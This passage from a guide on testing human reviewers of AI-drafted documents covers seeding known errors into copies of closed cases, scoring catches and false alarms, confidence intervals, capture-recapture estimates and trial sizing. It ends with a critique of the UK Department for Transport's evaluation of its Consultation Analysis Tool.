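The best source of seeded errors is a record of mistakes that got through before, in the same office or elsewhere:

| Past failure | Seeded error for a test draft |
|---|---|
| South Africa's draft AI policy cited articles that real journals had never published | Replace a reference with an invented article in a real journal |
| A litigant cited real sections of a law for things they did not say | Change "may appeal by 14 May" to "may appeal" |
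| Kingsland's water ordinance had an annual charge that people were supposed to pay once | Change a one-off fee to a yearly one |
| A Florida filing left out every case against its position | Delete the paragraph about the main objection |

Errors planted to test reviewers should not be too easy to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted errors in psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The systems found his first batch so easily that he had to start again. He made the second batch harder partly by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how the main measure was calculated. The best system found 71 of the 100 new errors. Seven errors were missed by every system, all of them omissions.

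People may do better or worse than these systems, but *For the record*, a review of AI-written clinical notes, reports that omissions may also be particularly hard for clinicians to notice. A test without omissions would therefore probably make human review look better than it is.

A missing item counts as an error only if a competent person would have included it. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit that found six omissions in 50 AI drafts. Doctors had left the same item out of 58% of the matching notes they wrote by hand. Before deleting something from a test draft, an office should ask two experienced colleagues whether it belongs there.

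The number of errors per draft also matters, because people search harder when they often find something. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used a clean copy of each paper and three copies with up to four errors each. The errors ranged from subtle to blatant. An office could use the same design with fewer errors per copy and give each reviewer only one version of a document.

### Keeping seeded errors out of real documents

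An office should never put an error into a draft it intends to release. The lawyer in *JMOR* said he had confused two versions of a filing, and an office that planted errors in live drafts could make the same mistake and release the version with the planted errors.

A safer procedure starts with a copy of a closed case or a published report:

1. Someone outside the review team changes the names, inserts the error and records it in a list that reviewers cannot open.
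2. The release system puts the file's number on a block list, so that approving it cannot send it anywhere.
3. The test draft joins the ordinary queue and looks like any other draft.
4. After the reviewer finishes, the test manager withdraws the draft and checks it off the list.

Test drafts also have to stay out of the document collection the AI system searches. Otherwise the system could retrieve a deliberately wrong appeal deadline months later and copy it into a real letter.

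*Human review*, part of an audit toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, includes an optional "mystery shopping" test, in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading information to see whether their input is meaningful. The ICO expects organisations to document how they sample outputs, the sample size and the accuracy they require. An office that plants errors in drafts to test its reviewers should likewise decide beforehand which result would make it change the review.

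### Scoring the test

A reviewer should get credit for catching an error only if the correction is right. Someone who notices that a deadline is wrong and replaces it with another wrong date has not protected the recipient. The office can record these cases separately from unnoticed errors, because they suggest a different remedy.

The office also has to count false alarms, which are correct statements that the reviewer changes or queries. Otherwise, someone who queried every statement would get a perfect score. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the monitoring of AI as a signal detection task, in which a person has to tell real problems from harmless variation. Suppose a document has 500 statements, of which 10 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors but also queries 5% of the correct statements will raise 8 justified queries and about 25 unjustified ones.

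Some apparent false alarms will be real errors that the office did not know about, so people should verify the issues a reviewer raises before counting them as right or wrong. The office should measure missed errors separately, by planting known mistakes. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used both methods to test an AI checker on published papers, with 90 planted mistakes.

The score should also include how long each check took and how sure reviewers were of each judgement, which the office should ask before they see the answers. If reviewers were "very sure" about 40 statements and wrong about ten of them, the office should not use their confidence to decide which drafts need a second check.

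### What 24 out of 30 shows

When planning its staffing, the invented office with 400 letters a day assumed that an eight-minute check finds 80% of errors. To test this, it deliberately puts one error in each of 30 letters. Reviewers find 24 of them, or 80%, but another 30 letters could easily have given a different result.

The Wilson interval gives a range for the true detection rate. With *p* as the share found, *n* as the number of seeded errors and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

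(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If reviewers catch 24 of 30 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 63% to 90%. With 100 faulty letters a day, the office could be sending out between 10 and 37 of them, although it planned for 20. It would need about 250 seeded errors to narrow the interval to roughly five percentage points either side.

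A simpler textbook formula drops the *z*² terms, but it fails when the detection rate is near 0% or 100%. If reviewers found all 30 errors, the simpler formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 89% to 100%.

A high detection rate can still leave errors in most long documents. If reports contain an average of five errors and reviewers find 80% of them, an average of one remains. If errors occur independently at a constant average rate, the number per report follows a Poisson distribution. If reviewers are also equally likely to catch each error, about 63% of reports (1 − e^(−1)) still contain at least one after review.

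| Detection rate | Average errors left per report | Reports with at least one error left |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 1.9 | 84% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 63% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 98% | 0.1 | 10% |

Real errors may cluster, because one bad source can cause errors throughout a chapter. If half of the reports had no errors and the other half averaged ten, an 80% detection rate would still leave an average of one error per report, but only about 43% of reports would contain any. Those reports would average about 2.3 errors each instead of 1.6.

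### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

An office can also estimate how many errors reviewers missed in a real draft, without seeding any. Two reviewers check the draft separately and compare what they found. The more errors that only one of them found, the more there probably are that both missed. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) describes how software teams use this method, called capture-recapture, to decide whether to keep inspecting a document.

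The estimate for the errors that both missed is:

errors only A found × errors only B found / errors both found

Suppose reviewer A finds 12 errors and reviewer B finds 10, with 6 in common. A alone found 6 and B alone found 4, so the estimate is 6 × 4 / 6 = 4 errors that both missed. If they had only 3 in common, the estimate would be 9 × 7 / 3 = 21.

The formula requires the reviewers' findings to be independent, a condition that *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) also states. This condition fails when some errors are much harder to find than others, even if the reviewers never speak to each other. Suppose a draft has ten wrong numbers, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of catching, and ten omissions, which each has a 10% chance of catching. On average, each reviewer finds ten errors, about eight of which the other also finds. The formula estimates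 that both reviewers missed less than one error, when they actually both missed about eight.

The estimate of total errors will be too high if one reviewer checks the sources and the other searches the file for omissions, because they will find few of the same errors. If they find none in common, the formula divides by zero.

The office should confirm each reported error before using the formula, and be wary of a low estimate. A high estimate from two reviewers who did the same job is a good reason to check the draft again.

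### A trial of three report formats

Seeded errors can also show whether an interactive report is worth building. The trial would compare three versions of the same AI drafts:

- **Plain draft:** the text with ordinary references.
- **Static report:** the same text with the supporting passages, calculations and assumptions printed beside the main statements.
- **Interactive report:** the same material, which reviewers can open, filter and search.

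All reviewers should have access to the original files. Comparing the plain draft with the static report then shows the effect of the added evidence, and comparing the static report with the interactive one shows whether the buttons and filters add anything. An office that compared only the plain and interactive versions might pay for software when a printed appendix would have worked as well.

The seeded errors should include some that the evidence display does not reveal, such as a relevant page that the extractor left out. If the display revealed every error, the test would favour the interactive report and could not show whether reviewers trust it too much. The people who score the answers should not know which format each reviewer used.

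Suppose reviewers find 60% of the errors in the plain draft, and the office wants to be able to detect a rise to 75%. "80% power" means that, if the rise is real, the trial has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. The number of independent judgements needed for each format is:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.60)² ≈ 150

This covers one planned comparison. If the office tests all three pairs and corrects for the added chance of a false result, it needs about 200 per format. Detecting a smaller rise, from 60% to 70%, takes about 350 even for one comparison. The interface studies with 12 and 14 people were far too small to detect differences like these.

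Several judgements by one reviewer are not independent, because a careful reviewer tends to do well on all of them. If each reviewer judges *m* errors, the office has to multiply the required number of judgements by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *ρ* measures how alike one reviewer's results are. With ten errors per reviewer and an assumed *ρ* of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9. Each format then needs 285 judgements, which takes 29 reviewers, and the whole trial needs 87 reviewers.

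Few offices have that many reviewers. Several offices could run the trial jointly, or each reviewer could use all three formats on different documents, in random order. The second option needs fewer people because it compares each reviewer's results across formats. However, a reviewer who learns about a typical omission from the interactive report may then look for it in the plain draft. The trial also needs several dozen different errors, since 150 judgements of the same five errors would show little about how well reviewers catch others.

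### The Department for Transport's evaluation

The UK's Department for Transport has published one of the most detailed government tests of an AI drafting aid. It runs about 55 consultations a year and developed its Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) with the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes how the tool works:

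1. Several runs of Google's Gemini models each propose themes from the responses, and another step merges them. The tool also looks for "golden insights", rare points that could matter for policy.
2. Officials read a random sample of responses and change the list of themes.
3. Several model runs vote on which themes each response mentions.

The department tested the themes and the mapping in two ways. In the blind design, people analysed the responses without seeing CAT's work. It covered 11 questions, about 9,100 responses and 165 themes that people had identified. The department used a language model to check whether each of CAT's themes matched a human one, having first tested the model against labelled examples (F1 of 0.8). In the live design, officials started from CAT's output and changed what they disagreed with. It covered 32 questions and 198,000 responses for themes, but only 720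 sampled responses for the mapping.

| Measure | Blind | Live |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people's themes that CAT found (recall) | 75% | 90% |
| Share of CAT's themes that matched people's (precision) | 50% | 91% |
| F1 for mapping | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Raw agreement on mapping | 93% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa for mapping | 0.71 | 0.91 |

CAT therefore missed 41 of the 165 themes that people found when working independently. The low precision is harder to interpret because some of the extra themes may be real points that people overlooked and others may be hallucinations, and the department did not separate them.

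Raw agreement makes the mapping look better than it is, because most themes don't apply to most responses. If a question has 12 themes and each response mentions one, a tool that assigned no themes would agree with people on 92% of the labels. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The live scores are also higher for reasons unrelated to accuracy. A reviewer who changed nothing would give CAT a perfect score, even if the mapping was wrong. The Department for Transport acknowledges this risk of anchoring. The two designs also used different questions, and the department improved the tool between some of the pilots, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from anchoring. Consult's 83% has the same weakness because the reviewers had seen its themes.

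The department also tested whether CAT agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other. Across ten questions, the average kappa was 0.56 between CAT and people and 0.52 between people. But for eight of the questions, paid crowd-workers had both written the answers and labelled them. On the one question where the department's own researchers worked blind, they agreed with each other more (0.77) than CAT agreed with the human analysis (0.60). That comparison used only 50 responses, but it is the closest to the professional review that CAT is supposed to replace.

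A check for demographic bias found almost no difference in mapping accuracy between groups. It covered three questions, and only 11 respondents were 70 or older. The department did not test whether CAT is more likely to miss themes that matter to particular groups.

### What the department concluded about human oversight

The Department for Transport concludes that officials should spend their time on the list of themes and on the final report, and that checking the mapping can be optional. It reasons that people choose whether to answer a consultation, so the exact number who raise a point does not represent public opinion. This is sensible if the report uses phrases such as "a common view", but less convincing if a minister sees a ranked chart. CAT shows confidence intervals for each theme, but these cover only the variation between samples of responses and would not reveal whether the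 tool consistently misread one kind of reply.

The department built a calculator to work out how many responses officials should read. Reviewing 100 responses took 160 minutes on average. In the department's example, with 5,000 responses and 15 themes that each appear in at least 5% of them, reading 120 gives about 95% confidence that every theme appears in the sample. But a sample of 120 has a 30% chance of missing a point that 1% of people raise. Officials also review the golden insights, but this helps only if CAT has found the rare point.

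The evaluation does not demonstrate the department's claim that human review brings the chance of finding all the main themes close to 100%. In the live design, the officials' final list counts as the truth, so a theme that both CAT and the officials missed could not lower the score. The calculator shows how likely a theme is to appear in the sample, but someone still has to notice it. All 15 users who gave feedback would recommend CAT, but that doesn't show whether any themes were missed.

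The department already has most of what it needs to test whether review catches errors. It could give new reviewers CAT's lists from the blind design, along with the responses but not the human analysis, and count how many of the 41 missing themes they restore. The test would use the tool's real errors, so the department would not have to invent any.

### Objections to seeded tests

Invented errors may not resemble real ones. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a language model inserted contradictions into research papers. People rated 50 of the contradictions and found that 34% did not fit coherently with the surrounding sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-generated. Errors that fit poorly are easier to notice, so tests that use them probably overstate how well reviewers do, while tests that use very subtle errors could understate it. Litvak also points out that nobody knows how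 common each type of error is in real papers, so a total score may give too much weight to rare types.

This objection is serious for a single detection rate but matters less for comparisons. If reviewers find 24 of 30 errors with one format and 15 of a matched 30 with another, the second format has a problem even if the errors are somewhat artificial. Offices can also test reviewers on real mistakes discovered after release, and report the results for real and artificial errors separately.

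The staff time a test takes is a weaker objection for a large office. In the example with 400 letters a day, preparing 30 seeded letters at half an hour each takes 15 hours, and checking them takes 4. Reviewers and drafters there spend about 1,600 hours a month on checks and rework, so a monthly test would add just over 1%. An office that handles only 30 letters a month cannot double its workload for a test, but it could seed one or two letters a month and combine the results over a year or two, or share test drafts with similar offices.

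Hidden tests could also damage trust, particularly if reviewers think managers are trying to catch them out. The office should tell reviewers that it runs tests, without saying when, and show them the errors afterwards. Knowing about the tests may make reviewers more careful, so the results will reflect how they work when they expect tests, which is acceptable if the tests continue.

Managers should not use the results to rank individuals or to decide warnings and bonuses, because each reviewer sees too few seeded letters. When 13 reviewers share 30 letters, each gets two or three. Someone who catches the errors in two out of three could plausibly have a true detection rate anywhere between 21% and 94%.
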